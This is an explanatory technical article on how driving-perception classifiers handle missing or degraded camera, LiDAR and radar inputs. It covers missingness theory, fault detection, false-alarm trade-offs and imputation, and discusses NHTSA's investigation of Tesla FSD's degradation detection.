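# Missing sensor inputs in learned driving classifiers: indicator features, conditional use of inputs and the risks of silent imputation

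## What it means for a driving classifier's input to be missing

A learned classifier sorts inputs into categories using a rule fitted to recorded examples. Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use such classifiers to interpret readings from cameras, radar and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The rule requires a fixed list of numbers, but on the road some of them may be absent or no longer describe the scene, for example when low sun blinds a camera, a cable works loose or a lorry stands between the car and a pedestrian. A missing input is any value that the classifier needs but does not have in usable form. Statisticians have had a theory of missing values since the 1970s, usually illustrated with surveys and medical records, and most of it applies to vehicles. Driving adds to the difficulty because the car must act within a fraction of a second and often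 nothing in the data marks a value as missing.

### From sensor to brake

Suppose a classifier decides whether there is an obstacle in the car's lane near enough to call for braking. The label $y$ is 1 if there is one and 0 if not. The classifier has three inputs, invented for illustration. The camera feature $x_1$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the image of the lane resembles a vehicle, a person or some other object. The LiDAR feature $x_2$ is the number of laser returns from above the road surface in the lane, and the radar feature $x_3$ is the strength of the strongest echo from the lane. The classifier estimates the probability that $y=1$, and the car brakes when that estimate exceeds a set threshold. Real networks use many thousands of features, but three are enough to show what goes wrong when inputs are missing.

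*Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the processing chain to which such a classifier belongs. Sensors deliver raw readings, and perception software turns them into objects with positions and speeds. Further software interprets what other road users are doing, chooses a behaviour such as following or stopping, and plans a path around obstacles. Control software then operates the brakes, throttle and steering. The planner avoids only the obstacles that perception reports, so if one sensor misses a pedestrian and no other sensor detects him, the car will neither steer around him nor brake for him.

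Whether another sensor can make up for a missing one depends on what each measures. According to *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a widely used public dataset of driving recordings, cameras capture edges, colour and lighting, which makes them good for recognising objects but poor for placing them in three dimensions. LiDAR locates surfaces very accurately, but its points are sparse, carry less information about what the object is, and typically reach only 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly from the Doppler shift of the echo, but its returns are even sparser and less precise in position. A car therefore mainly loses accuracy in locating objects if its LiDAR is missing, and in recognising them if its cameras are.

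### Four ways to lose an input

The simplest case is sensor dropout, in which a sensor or its data stream stops delivering usable data during driving. For example, if the LiDAR's power supply fails on the motorway, $x_2$ stops arriving. The effect depends on the car's sensor layout. The recording vehicles used by Caesar and colleagues carried six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR, so a single camera failure would have left a gap in one direction, while a LiDAR failure would have removed all LiDAR measurements.

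Data can also be lost or arrive too late while the sensor is working properly. For example, a congested network can delay a camera frame until after the classifier has had to produce an answer. A mild form of this problem occurs even in a car with no faults. The cameras in the nuScenes vehicles ran at 12 frames a second and the LiDAR at 20 scans a second, so at least eight scans each second had no camera frame of their own. Software can pair such a scan with the latest available image, but a car approaching at 50 km/h covers a little over a metre between frames, and each lost frame adds the same distance again. The designer has to choose the age at which a value stops being usable.

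Degradation is harder to identify, because the sensor still delivers numbers on time and in the right format. When glare whites out part of the image, or dirt and spray cover the lens, $x_1$ still holds a score between 0 and 1. Degradation can also add false data. In the recordings that Pandharipande and colleagues reproduce, fog, rain and snow blur the camera image, while snowflakes fill the LiDAR scan with dense false points. In the braking example, snow would raise $x_2$ on an empty road.

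Occlusion occurs when something blocks the line of sight to part of the scene while the sensor still works. For example, a pedestrian may be about to step out from behind a lorry parked at the kerb. Every reading is correct, and the count of returns in the lane is a true zero, but the car has no information about the space behind the lorry. The obstruction can also be right in front of the sensor. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) treats temporary occlusion of the LiDAR as a common fault and simulates it by deleting every point within a range of angles.

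### Flagged and unflagged missingness

An absence is flagged if some part of the system has marked the value as unusable, and unflagged otherwise. A timer can flag a stream that has stopped sending data, but detecting a smeared lens takes subtler checks. An unflagged absence usually looks like a measurement. In the braking example, an empty road produces $x_2=0$, and a failed LiDAR may produce the same value if the software counts returns, since it has none.

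*Mapless Online Detection of Dynamic Objects in 3D Lidar* (2018) describes this problem on a car driven through Richmond Hill, Ontario. The software could not distinguish a laser pulse that had met nothing within range from a faulty return, and faulty returns often came from vehicles, darker ones in particular. It therefore did not treat maximum-range readings as evidence of free space. This choice had little effect because the lasers point downwards and normally hit the road. The same ambiguity is built into radar. As Pandharipande and colleagues explain, a typical receiver reports an object only when the echo exceeds a threshold computed from the average power in neighbouring cells, so a pedestrian whose echo is just below the threshold gives the same output as no pedestrian.

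NHTSA, the US federal road safety regulator, is also investigating unflagged degradation in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. It opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Tesla had installed software to detect degraded cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage in March 2026, counts nine incidents. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the impairing conditions or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The defect remains an allegation. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July that continues the investigation,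 NHTSA asks Tesla, among much else, which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise.

### The mask and Rubin's three mechanisms

The usual notation for missing inputs is a missingness mask, a vector $m$ with one entry per input, 1 where the input is missing and 0 where it is present (some papers use the reverse). Suppose the full inputs would have been $x=(0.7,\,12,\,5)$, but the LiDAR, which supplies the second input, is dead. Then $m=(0,1,0)$ and the classifier has $(0.7,\,\text{NA},\,5)$, where NA stands for "not available". An absence is unflagged when the true mask has a 1 and the system's copy has a 0 in the same position. One entry per sensor is too coarse for occlusion, so the mask then needs an entry for each region of the scene.

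In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by how the mask depends on the inputs. We write $x_{\text{obs}}$ for the inputs that are present. Data are *missing completely at random* if $P(m\mid x)=P(m)$, meaning that the loss doesn't depend on any of the values. The standard driving example is a loose connector that cuts out now and then, but this is slightly optimistic. If the connector cuts out mainly on rough roads, and rough roads change what the sensors return, the condition fails.

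Data are *missing at random* if $P(m\mid x)=P(m\mid x_{\text{obs}})$. The name is misleading, because the loss may depend on the inputs, but only on those that the system still has. Suppose a car has a light meter and a camera that tends to drop out in the dark. Losses then cluster at night, but among moments with the same recorded light level they are unrelated to what the camera would have shown. If the light level is not among the inputs, the camera's losses generally no longer satisfy the definition.

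Any other missing input is *missing not at random*, meaning that the loss depends on values the system does not have, often the lost value itself. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* shows two cars side by side on a rainy day. The white car has a normal scatter of LiDAR points and the black one has almost none, because the light returning from its paint was too weak for the sensor to register. *Robo3D* (2023), a set of robustness tests, imitates this by deleting a share of the points on vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles. It leaves the correct answers unchanged because the objects are still there. Dark paint probably has to combine with something else, such as rain, to make the return too weak to register. *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) reports tests on coloured targets about two and a half metres away, in which black gave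 a weaker signal but a measured distance only about two centimetres shorter than the other colours.

### Whether the absence is a clue

Rubin's mechanisms describe how the mask relates to the inputs, but they do not determine whether the mask helps to predict the label. *The Missing Indicator Method* (Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues, 2022) addresses this separately by defining missingness as informative if $m$ and $y$ are statistically dependent. In the example of the black car in the rain, missingness is informative if LiDAR returns vanish more often when a vehicle is there than when the lane is empty.

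Data missing at random or not at random can have uninformative missingness even when inputs and label are related, although Van Ness and colleagues say that it is always informative in that case. Suppose the camera fades in low light and obstacles are equally common by day and by night. The mask depends on the light level, and the inputs and label are related because the LiDAR count depends on the obstacle. But a faded camera gives no information about whether something is in the lane.

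The mask can also matter greatly when an input is lost completely at random, regardless of its value. In *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019) construct a case with one input, $x$, and a coin toss decides whether it is missing. The target is $x$ plus noise when the input is present and $3x$ plus noise when it is missing. Someone who recovered every lost value but forgot which ones had been lost could do no better than predict $2x$, which is wrong in both cases. Van Ness and colleagues consider such cases rare in practice.

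An engineer can test whether $m$ and $y$ are associated using labelled recordings, since every moment in them has a label. But the same recordings cannot show whether the data are missing at random, because that test would need the missing values.

### The best possible prediction

All this fixes what a method for missing inputs should aim at. The best available prediction uses everything that the car has, which is the surviving inputs and the fact that the others are gone:

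$$P(y=1 \mid x_{\text{obs}},\, m)$$

Josse and colleagues write the ideal predictor as a sum over masks, where each mask has its own function that contributes only when that mask occurs. Three inputs allow $2^3=8$ patterns of absence. For $m=(0,0,0)$, the function weighs camera, LiDAR and radar together. For $m=(0,1,0)$, the LiDAR is missing, and the function should give the radar more weight rather than just drop the LiDAR term, because the radar echo largely confirms what the LiDAR has already located when both work. For $m=(1,1,1)$, the function can use only how often there is an obstacle when every sensor is out. The number of functions doubles with each added input. The nuScenes vehicles have twelve sensors, which gives 4,096 patterns even if each sensor can only be wholly present or wholly absent, and no fleet will record enough driving to fit a separate function for each pattern.

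Bayes' rule shows what the mask contributes beyond the surviving inputs:

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid x_{\text{obs}},m)}{P(y=0\mid x_{\text{obs}},m)}=\frac{P(y=1\mid x_{\text{obs}})}{P(y=0\mid x_{\text{obs}})}\times\frac{P(m\mid x_{\text{obs}},y=1)}{P(m\mid x_{\text{obs}},y=0)}$$

The last factor is how often this pattern of missing inputs occurs with an obstacle divided by how often it occurs without one, given the same remaining readings. If it equals 1, the absence gives no further information about whether an obstacle is present. As an illustration, suppose the probability of an obstacle is 10% based on camera and radar alone, and LiDAR returns go missing twice as often when an obstacle is present. The missing returns then double the odds, raising the probability to about 18%.

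That factor belongs to a particular sensor on a particar car. If a developer replaces the LiDAR with one that detects wet black paint better, a missing return no longer suggests a vehicle, but the fitted classifier still treats it as evidence of one. This is missingness shift, a difference between training and deployment in the causes or rates of missing inputs. Josse and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where the training data are complete, a model can learn only the function for complete data. A developer who trains on clean recordings from well-maintained cars is close to this case.

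### How researchers score a perception network

Perception networks draw a three-dimensional box around each object and name its class. Researchers commonly report the quality of the boxes as two numbers, mean average precision (mAP) and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Caesar and colleagues introduced NDS and the version of mAP used with it, and *OmniScene* (2025), a more recent driving system, still reports its detection results in both.

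A detector attaches a confidence to each box. Precision is the share of its boxes that are right, recall the share of real objects that it finds, and a lower confidence cut-off usually buys recall at the expense of precision. Average precision condenses that trade-off into one figure, the area under the curve of precision against recall, leaving out the stretches where either is below 10%. A box counts as right if its centre lies close enough on the ground to the centre of a real object, and mAP is the average over four limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and ten classes of object. Half of NDS is mAP. The other half rewards small errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes, such as whether a person is sitting or standing:

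$$\text{NDS}=\tfrac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP}+\sum_{\text{five errors}}\big(1-\min(1,\text{error})\big)\Big]$$

Two early detectors, the LiDAR-only PointPillars and the camera-only MonoDIS, had nearly equal mAP (30.5% and 30.4%) but different NDS (45.3% and 38.4%). The NDS gap arose largely because MonoDIS misjudged speed by 1.55 metres per second on average, which gave it a zero for that term, while PointPillars was off by 0.32. Despite the similar mAP, results for individual classes differed widely. For bicycles, average precision was 1.1% with LiDAR and 24.5% with cameras, and for cars it was 68.4% and 47.8%. A network that loses its cameras may therefore drop only a few points overall and still become nearly unable to detect cyclists. The scores also barely reflect cases like the pedestrian behind the lorry, because the annotators labelled objects that at least one LiDAR or radar point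 had hit. Someone who stayed hidden from both sensors has no label, so a detector loses no points for missing them.

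## How the vehicle finds out that an input is missing

The mask that reaches the classifier is an estimate of which inputs are usable, made by a detector that may be a simple timer or another trained classifier. The detector can fail to flag a missing input, or it can put a 1 against a good reading and cause the classifier to ignore it. However well the classifier handles flagged absences, that ability does not help when the flag is wrong. Faults in data delivery are the easiest to detect, while it is much harder to tell whether data that arrived on time still describe the road.

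### Late, lost and repeated messages

Most control units in a vehicle send their readings over a shared network at a fixed rate, so a timer can detect when they stop. On many lorries the speed arrives every 100 milliseconds. If the receiver treats the speed as missing after 300 milliseconds without a message, a lorry at 80 km/h travels almost seven metres before the loss is detected. A shorter limit detects the loss sooner but also raises a false alarm whenever the network is briefly congested.

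A timer can't detect old data that arrives on time. If a camera's processor hangs and a gateway, which passes messages from one network to another, keeps resending the last frame, the timer never goes off. Senders therefore often add a counter that rises by one with each new message. A repeated number means old data, and a jump from 6 to 9 means that two messages were lost. The original sender has to set the counter, because a gateway that numbered the messages itself would hide the fault. Counters are also short, and one that runs from 0 to 15 and then restarts looks normal after exactly sixteen lost messages, so the receiver still needs the timer.

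These checks take little compute and are seldom wrong about whether an input was delivered. They don't test whether its content is usable, so a camera with mud on its lens passes all of them.

### Codes for "not available"

A control unit can also report that it has no value to send. SAE J1939, the standard for networks in lorries and buses, reserves the top of each number range for this purpose. Wheel-based vehicle speed takes up two bytes, which allow raw values from 0 to 65,535, and each step is worth 1/256 km/h. Raw values up to 64,255 are speeds, the highest being about 251 km/h. Values from 65,024 to 65,279 (FE00 to FEFF in hexadecimal) mean an error, and those from 65,280 to 65,535 (FF00 to FFFF) mean "not available". Software that ignores the reserved range and simply applies the scale to FFFF gets

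$$65{,}535 \times \tfrac{1}{256} = 255.996\ \text{km/h}.$$

The sender flagged the absence correctly, and the decoder turned the flag into a speed of 256 km/h.

A range check would still catch the mistake at this point, since no lorry drives that fast, but it may not after further processing. Suppose the software averages ten readings, nine of 80 km/h and one reserved code. The result is 97.6 km/h, which is wrong but believable. Clipping the speed to a maximum of 120 km/h would also turn the reserved code into a believable speed. The software therefore has to look for reserved codes before it scales, averages or clips anything.

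The standard encodes coolant temperature in one byte, with one degree per step starting at −40 °C, so a program that decodes the "not available" code as a temperature gets 215 °C. An on/off signal has two bits, where 00 means off, 01 on, 10 error and 11 not available. A program that treats every non-zero value as "on" will read a missing brake-switch signal as a pressed pedal.

Wrongly decoded values can also end up in training data. A classifier trained on these recordings may learn to associate 256 km/h with a fault and use the value as a crude missingness indicator. If a developer later corrects the decoder, the classifier loses a cue that developers didn't know it was using.

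### Frozen readings

A failed sensor may keep sending a valid number that never changes. Shekar, Rebelo de Sá and colleagues (2018), in *Building robust prediction models for defective sensor data using Artificial Neural Networks*, describe this fault in vehicle data from the parts maker Bosch, where a broken sensor often sticks at zero. Zero is a normal value for many signals, so a range check on them would not detect the fault. Shekar and colleagues were predicting wear in fuel systems from 149 signals. Several standard algorithms picked out much the same few signals as the most relevant, so one stuck sensor among them could make the prediction unreliable.

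The usual test is to look for readings that are too steady, because a working sensor nearly always fluctuates a little in its last digit. It is hard to decide how long to wait before treating the input as missing. Suppose a working sensor sends 20 readings a second and repeats its previous value half the time. Ten repeats in a row take half a second and happen by chance about every 100 seconds, while twenty take a second and happen by chance about every 29 hours. Waiting the extra half-second removes nearly all the false alarms, though real readings are less independent than this calculation assumes.

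A constant wheel-speed reading isn't evidence of a frozen sensor when the car is waiting at a red light, because the speed really is constant at zero. The check needs a second signal, such as satellite position, to establish whether the car is moving. A frozen camera stream is easier to detect. Electronic noise makes it very unlikely that two live frames will match in every pixel, so a single exact repeat is good evidence that the stream has frozen.

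Shekar and colleagues also describe the opposite fault, in which the ignition system's magnetic field distorts a few readings among many valid ones. A test for frozen readings will not find this fault, because it makes the signal vary more than usual.

### Dirt, glare and fog in the camera image

When a camera is working but its picture is poor, the vehicle has to detect the problem from the picture itself. *PRAM-R* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that computes three simple measures of the image and uses a language model to select which sensors to rely on. Average brightness indicates how much light there is. Contrast compares the bright and dark parts of the image, and falls in fog, rain and at night. Edge density counts sharp changes in brightness per unit of image area, and falls when detail is lost. The language model combines these with measures from the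 other sensors, the weather and the map, and gives each sensor a reliability score between 0 and 1. A sensor that scores below its threshold gets no weight in the fused result.

All three measures can also raise false alarms when the camera is clean and working. Brightness drops in a tunnel, and a snowy field has few edges. The plain back of a white lorry also has few edges when it fills the view, so an obstacle directly ahead can be mistaken for a blocked lens.

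Mud on a camera lens stays at the same pixels while the scene moves past, so software can detect it by comparing frames over several seconds and marking the parts that never change. This doesn't work when the car is standing still, and a lorry that the car follows at a constant distance can be mistaken for mud because it hardly moves in the image. Glare is easier to recognise because it drives pixels to their maximum value, although a white van in sunlight can do the same. Glare often covers only part of the picture, so a single flag for the whole camera would either discard usable pixels or accept unusable ones. If the sun blots out the left-hand kerb, a mask should mark that region as missing and keep the lane ahead.

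A developer can instead train a classifier on pictures labelled as clear, dirty, dazzled or foggy. This classifier can combine cues that no single threshold captures, but it depends on its training examples. If few of them show airborne dust, it may well miss such dust on the road, and the main classifier then receives a useless picture with a mask that marks it as usable.

### Gaps and clutter in the LiDAR scan

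For LiDAR, Zhang and colleagues measure the number of points per cell of space, the share of points with abnormal intensity or position, and the ratio of measured to expected reflectivity. Counting points alone is not enough, because dirt on the sensor's window removes points while snowflakes add them. Heavy snow could leave the count close to normal even though many of the points no longer come from the road or vehicles.

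A count of LiDAR returns for each direction is more useful than a total. The lower beams of a roof-mounted LiDAR point at the road, so on level ground the software can estimate where each should land. If a 30-degree sector returns no road points for several scans while its neighbours look normal, something is probably blocking it. This rule would raise a false alarm beside a steep drop, or on standing water that reflects the laser away from the sensor.

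This kind of check would detect the blocked range of angles that *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* simulates, but would probably miss the black car in that paper's rainy scene, because the road around the car still returns light and the hole in the scan is no bigger than a vehicle. Blockage is harder to detect with radar, because an empty road and a blocked radar can both produce few echoes. Zhang and colleagues treat a low number of radar targets as a sign of occlusion or a weak signal, which would often be wrong on a quiet road at night.

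### Disagreement between sensors

A second sensor can reveal a fault that the first cannot detect in itself. If the radar has a strong echo 40 metres ahead and the camera detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. With only two sensors, the vehicle can't determine which. A third allows a majority vote, provided that all three could have detected the object. At 200 metres, for example, radar may be the only sensor with enough range, so a missing LiDAR return is not evidence that the radar is wrong.

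*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends such consistency checks, and its analysis suggests that they should compare the sensors before the network combines them. Object detectors like the two tested in the paper commonly propose objects from the camera image and keep only the radar measurements that match a proposal. If the camera misses a car, such a detector also discards the radar echo that would have revealed the mistake, so a check on its output finds no conflict.

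Majority voting also relies on sensors failing independently. Suppose the camera is unusable 0.5% of the time and the radar 0.1%. If the failures are independent, both are out together in only five moments per million. That figure is too low if heavy spray or a shared power supply can affect both sensors. It also doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose the moment and may be able to affect several sensors at once. An attacker can also target the detector, since a false alarm may lead the car to ignore a healthy sensor.

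Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of deliberate interference by running altered nuScenes recordings through five networks that combine camera and radar. In the two object detectors, the strongest blurring of the front camera reduced mAP by about a quarter, from 47.3% to 35.3% in one and from 36.3% to 27.2% in the other. Removing 70% of the radar points reduced mAP by only about 3% in relative terms. The other three networks estimate distances, and the mildest setting of one kind of blur more than tripled the error of one of them.

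Medium blur did almost as much harm as the strongest blur. In the better object detector, mAP under vertical motion blur fell to 40.7%, then 36.1%, then 35.4% as the blur increased. A fault check that flags only completely useless images would therefore miss blur that already does most of the harm. The experiments disturbed one sensor at a time, so they don't show how these networks behave when camera and radar fail together, which is also when comparing the two is least useful.

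### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms if blockage is rare. Take an invented camera that is blocked in 0.5% of frames, with a detector that flags 95% of blocked frames and 1% of clear ones. Out of 100,000 frames, 500 are blocked and the detector flags 475 of them. It also flags 995 of the 99,500 clear frames. The probability that a flagged frame is really blocked is

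$$P(\text{blocked}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.005\times0.95}{0.005\times0.95+0.995\times0.01}\approx 32\%.$$

About two alarms in three are false, because clear frames outnumber blocked ones by 199 to 1. At the nuScenes camera rate of 12 frames a second, 100,000 frames cover about 2.3 hours of driving, so a false alarm would occur about every eight seconds on average. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable than an alarm, since only 25 of the 98,530 unflagged frames are blocked.

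The 32% share of true alarms depends on the driving conditions as well as the detector. In winter slush that blocks the lens in 10% of frames, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A share measured in a dry summer is therefore a poor estimate of the share in January.

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. The following settings, also invented, show what happens in the same 100,000 frames:

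| Threshold | Blocked frames flagged | Clear frames flagged | Blocked frames missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 5 | 4,975 | 9% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 25 | 995 | 32% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 100 | about 100 | 80% |

Which is best depends on the cost of each error. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of missing a blockage and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a needless alarm. The alarm is worth raising when

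$$P(\text{blocked}\mid\text{score})>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If missing a blockage is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the car should react once the probability of blockage exceeds about 1%. That threshold makes sense for washing the lens or relying a little less on the camera, but less sense for braking hard or handing control to the driver, because needless braking can cause a crash and drivers learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong. A car can use the same score with a low threshold for mild reactions and a high one for drastic reactions.

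The false alarms also affect what a classifier learns from the mask. If two thirds of the flagged frames are clear, a classifier trained with those flags will learn that a flagged camera is usually still worth using. If a later software update makes the detector stricter about raising flags, a flag will indicate a real problem more often than it did in training.

### Smoothing and the delay it causes

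Developers can suppress brief false alarms by requiring the detector to flag several frames in a row. If the medium detector's errors were independent, requiring three flags in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm from 1% on one clear frame to one in a million on three, and the detector would still flag 86% of sequences of three blocked frames. The actual gain is much smaller because the errors are far from independent. A reflection on a wet road that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in the next.

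Another method is a running average that gives recent frames more weight. Zhang and colleagues smooth the weight of each sensor in this way. Applied to a blockage score $r_t$, with a time $\Delta t$ between frames, it reads

$$s_t=\alpha r_t+(1-\alpha)s_{t-1},\qquad \alpha=1-e^{-\Delta t/\tau}.$$

A larger time constant $\tau$ makes the smoothed score respond more slowly. If the camera goes from clear to fully blocked in an instant, the score takes about $-\tau\ln(1-\theta)$ to reach the threshold $\theta$. With $\tau$ at one second and a threshold of 0.5, the delay is about 0.7 seconds, so a car at 100 km/h travels 19 metres before it flags the missing input. With a threshold of 0.8, the delay is 1.6 seconds and the distance is 45 metres.

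If a sensor's score hovers around the threshold, the sensor keeps switching in and out. To reduce this, Zhang and colleagues set one threshold for switching a sensor off and a higher one for switching it back on (hysteresis). With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, a sensor with a reliability of 0.5 stays in its previous state. Hysteresis reduced switching by 87.2% in their synthetic tests, but that figure counts only switches, so a detector that held on to a wrong verdict would score just as well. Their design also adds delay because the language model runs in a slower loop than the driving software, which uses the last available verdict in the meantime.

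### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

NHTSA is investigating a detector of this kind in Tesla's FSD, which is in use on public roads. When the agency opened the preliminary stage, PE24031, in October 2024, it suspected broadly that FSD failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By the time it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026, it had narrowed its suspicion to FSD's degradation detection, which allegedly fails to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and nine crashes, in which one pedestrian died and one other person was injured.

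Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021 and developed the degradation detector as it moved to cameras alone. According to NHTSA, Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to the agency. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA alleges that alerts were missing or late in the crashes it reviewed. It also found further crashes in similar surroundings in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar might have detected those vehicles, but nothing published so far establishes that it would have prevented any of the crashes.

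Tesla's position is known mainly from the agency's documents. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but did not say that it would have prevented them or claim any effect on the other six. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Its website states that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA has asked whether other public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

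The nine crashes cannot be used to estimate how often the detector fails, because a drive on which FSD detected the glare and warned the driver in time leaves no crash report. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

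In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA requests the figures needed to judge the detector. For each condition in which FSD recognises poor visibility and hands control to the driver, Tesla is to give four time intervals:

- from the moment the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection until any alert to the driver
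- from the alert until FSD disengages.

For every crash, NHTSA also wants the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. These intervals would help the agency tell whether the system never detected the problem, detected it too late, or warned the driver in time but without effect. The last possibility matters because Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons for these changes and for any study of their effect on drivers.

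The letter also covers the trade-off between missed blockages and needless alarms. Tesla has to report true and false positives and negatives for two versions of its detector, the thresholds it used, and how many training examples contained fog, glare or dust. For each update since April 2023, NHTSA wants to know what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this affected the rate of missed detections. NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public.

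An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline for some of them and kept the original date for the rest (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was still running in October, and the alleged defect remained unproven (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026).

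## Imputing missing values without telling the classifier

Most neural networks need a number in every input position, so when a LiDAR fails, the software has to substitute a value for the missing reading. Statisticians call this imputation. It is silent if neither the classifier nor the software after it can distinguish the substitute from a measurement. This happens when the fault isn't flagged, but also when a program fills the gap correctly and then discards the mask that records which values were missing. Each substitute relies on an assumption about the road, and different wrong assumptions cause different driving errors.

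### Zeros and averages

Zero is the simplest substitute, but its meaning depends on the signal. A zero count of LiDAR returns from the lane indicates an empty road, so the car drives on. A zero distance to the nearest object indicates that something is touching the bumper, so the car brakes unnecessarily. Many networks also rescale their inputs so that the average becomes zero, and a camera pixel filled with zero after that step is mid-grey, not black.

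Zeros do more damage when a classifier combines inputs. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h behind another at 95 km/h, and its classifier subtracts the speed of the car ahead from its own speed to find that the gap is closing at 5 km/h. If zero replaces the speed of the car ahead, the gap seems to close at 100 km/h and the following car brakes hard. If zero replaces the following car's own speed, the gap seems to open at 95 km/h and the car does not react to the one it is catching up with.

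*Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* (2019) reports a related problem in neural networks, where the output varies widely with the number of missing entries. A unit in a network adds up weighted inputs, so replacing a missing value with zero removes a term. If a hundred inputs contribute 0.1 each, the sum is 10, and it drops to 7 when thirty are missing. In later layers, the lower sum may count as weaker evidence of an obstacle. The paper proposes a correction, but any such correction requires the number of missing inputs, which silent imputation discards.

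Replacing a missing value with its training average keeps such sums near their usual level, but it assumes that the situation is typical, and an emergency is not. If vehicles ahead are 45 metres away on average and a car loses its distance reading 12 metres behind a lorry, the classifier receives 45 metres as the distance.

Filling in the average also biases the prediction when the classifier's response is curved. In an example from Josse and colleagues, the input is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the target is its square plus noise. When the input is missing, the best prediction is the average of the squares, 1/3, but a model trained on complete data and given the average input, 1/2, predicts 1/4. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car that filled in its average speed would, on average, underestimate the distance it needs.

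### Held, interpolated and predicted values

Holding the last value assumes the scene hardly changes during the gap. This is reasonable for one lost LiDAR scan. At 20 scans a second, the held value is 50 milliseconds old, and a car ahead that has just begun to brake at 8 m/s² comes only a centimetre closer in that time.

Holding the last LiDAR values is dangerous during longer dropouts. Suppose one car follows another at a distance of 30 metres, both at 100 km/h, and its LiDAR fails just as the car in front starts braking at 8 m/s². Two seconds later the cars are 14 metres apart and closing at 58 km/h, while the held values still show 30 metres and no closing speed. If nothing else makes the second car brake, it hits the first about 2.7 seconds after the LiDAR fails.

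Extending the latest trend helps a little. Suppose the LiDAR fails half a second into the braking, when the gap is 29 metres and closing at 4 metres per second. A straight-line forecast gives a gap of 25 metres one second later, but the actual gap is 21 metres. The error is half what it would be if the last value were held, but the forecast still overstates the gap because it assumes a constant closing speed despite the braking.

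Interpolation draws a line between the readings before and after a gap, so it works on recordings but not in a moving car, which doesn't have the later reading yet. Developers who interpolate sensor readings or other road users' trajectories in their training data therefore train the classifier on substitute values that the car cannot compute while driving. Interpolation also misses anything that begins and ends within the gap, such as a cyclist who crosses the lane between two readings that show it empty.

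In *ModalPatch*, Li, Ma and Li (2026) replace the straight line with a trained network. Their module stores the features from each sensor's last six frames, predicts how the features have changed, and adds that change to the latest frame. They attached it to four existing detectors, without retraining them, and randomly dropped camera and LiDAR inputs from nuScenes recordings. With 30% of each sensor's inputs dropped, the mAP of the detector CMT fell from 70.1% to 42.9% without the module, but only to 58.8% with it. The module helped BEVFusion much less at a drop rate of 50%, raising mAP from 27.7% to 31.4% and leaving NDS almost unchanged.

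These figures mainly cover short interruptions. If each drop was independent of the one before, as the description suggests, the average gap lasted two frames even at the highest rate. When a sensor stays out, the module has to store its own predictions as history, and errors can accumulate. Li and colleagues therefore estimate how uncertain the predicted features are at each location and give the more uncertain locations less weight when the module combines the sensors. The detector still receives an ordinary set of features, with nothing to show which ones were predicted.

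### Estimates from the other sensors

Software can also estimate a missing LiDAR reading from the camera and radar, using a regression fitted to moments when all three worked. Unlike a fixed average, the estimate responds to the current scene. This method assumes that the sensors' readings are related in the same way when the LiDAR is out, which is doubtful if spray has both blocked the LiDAR and blurred the camera.

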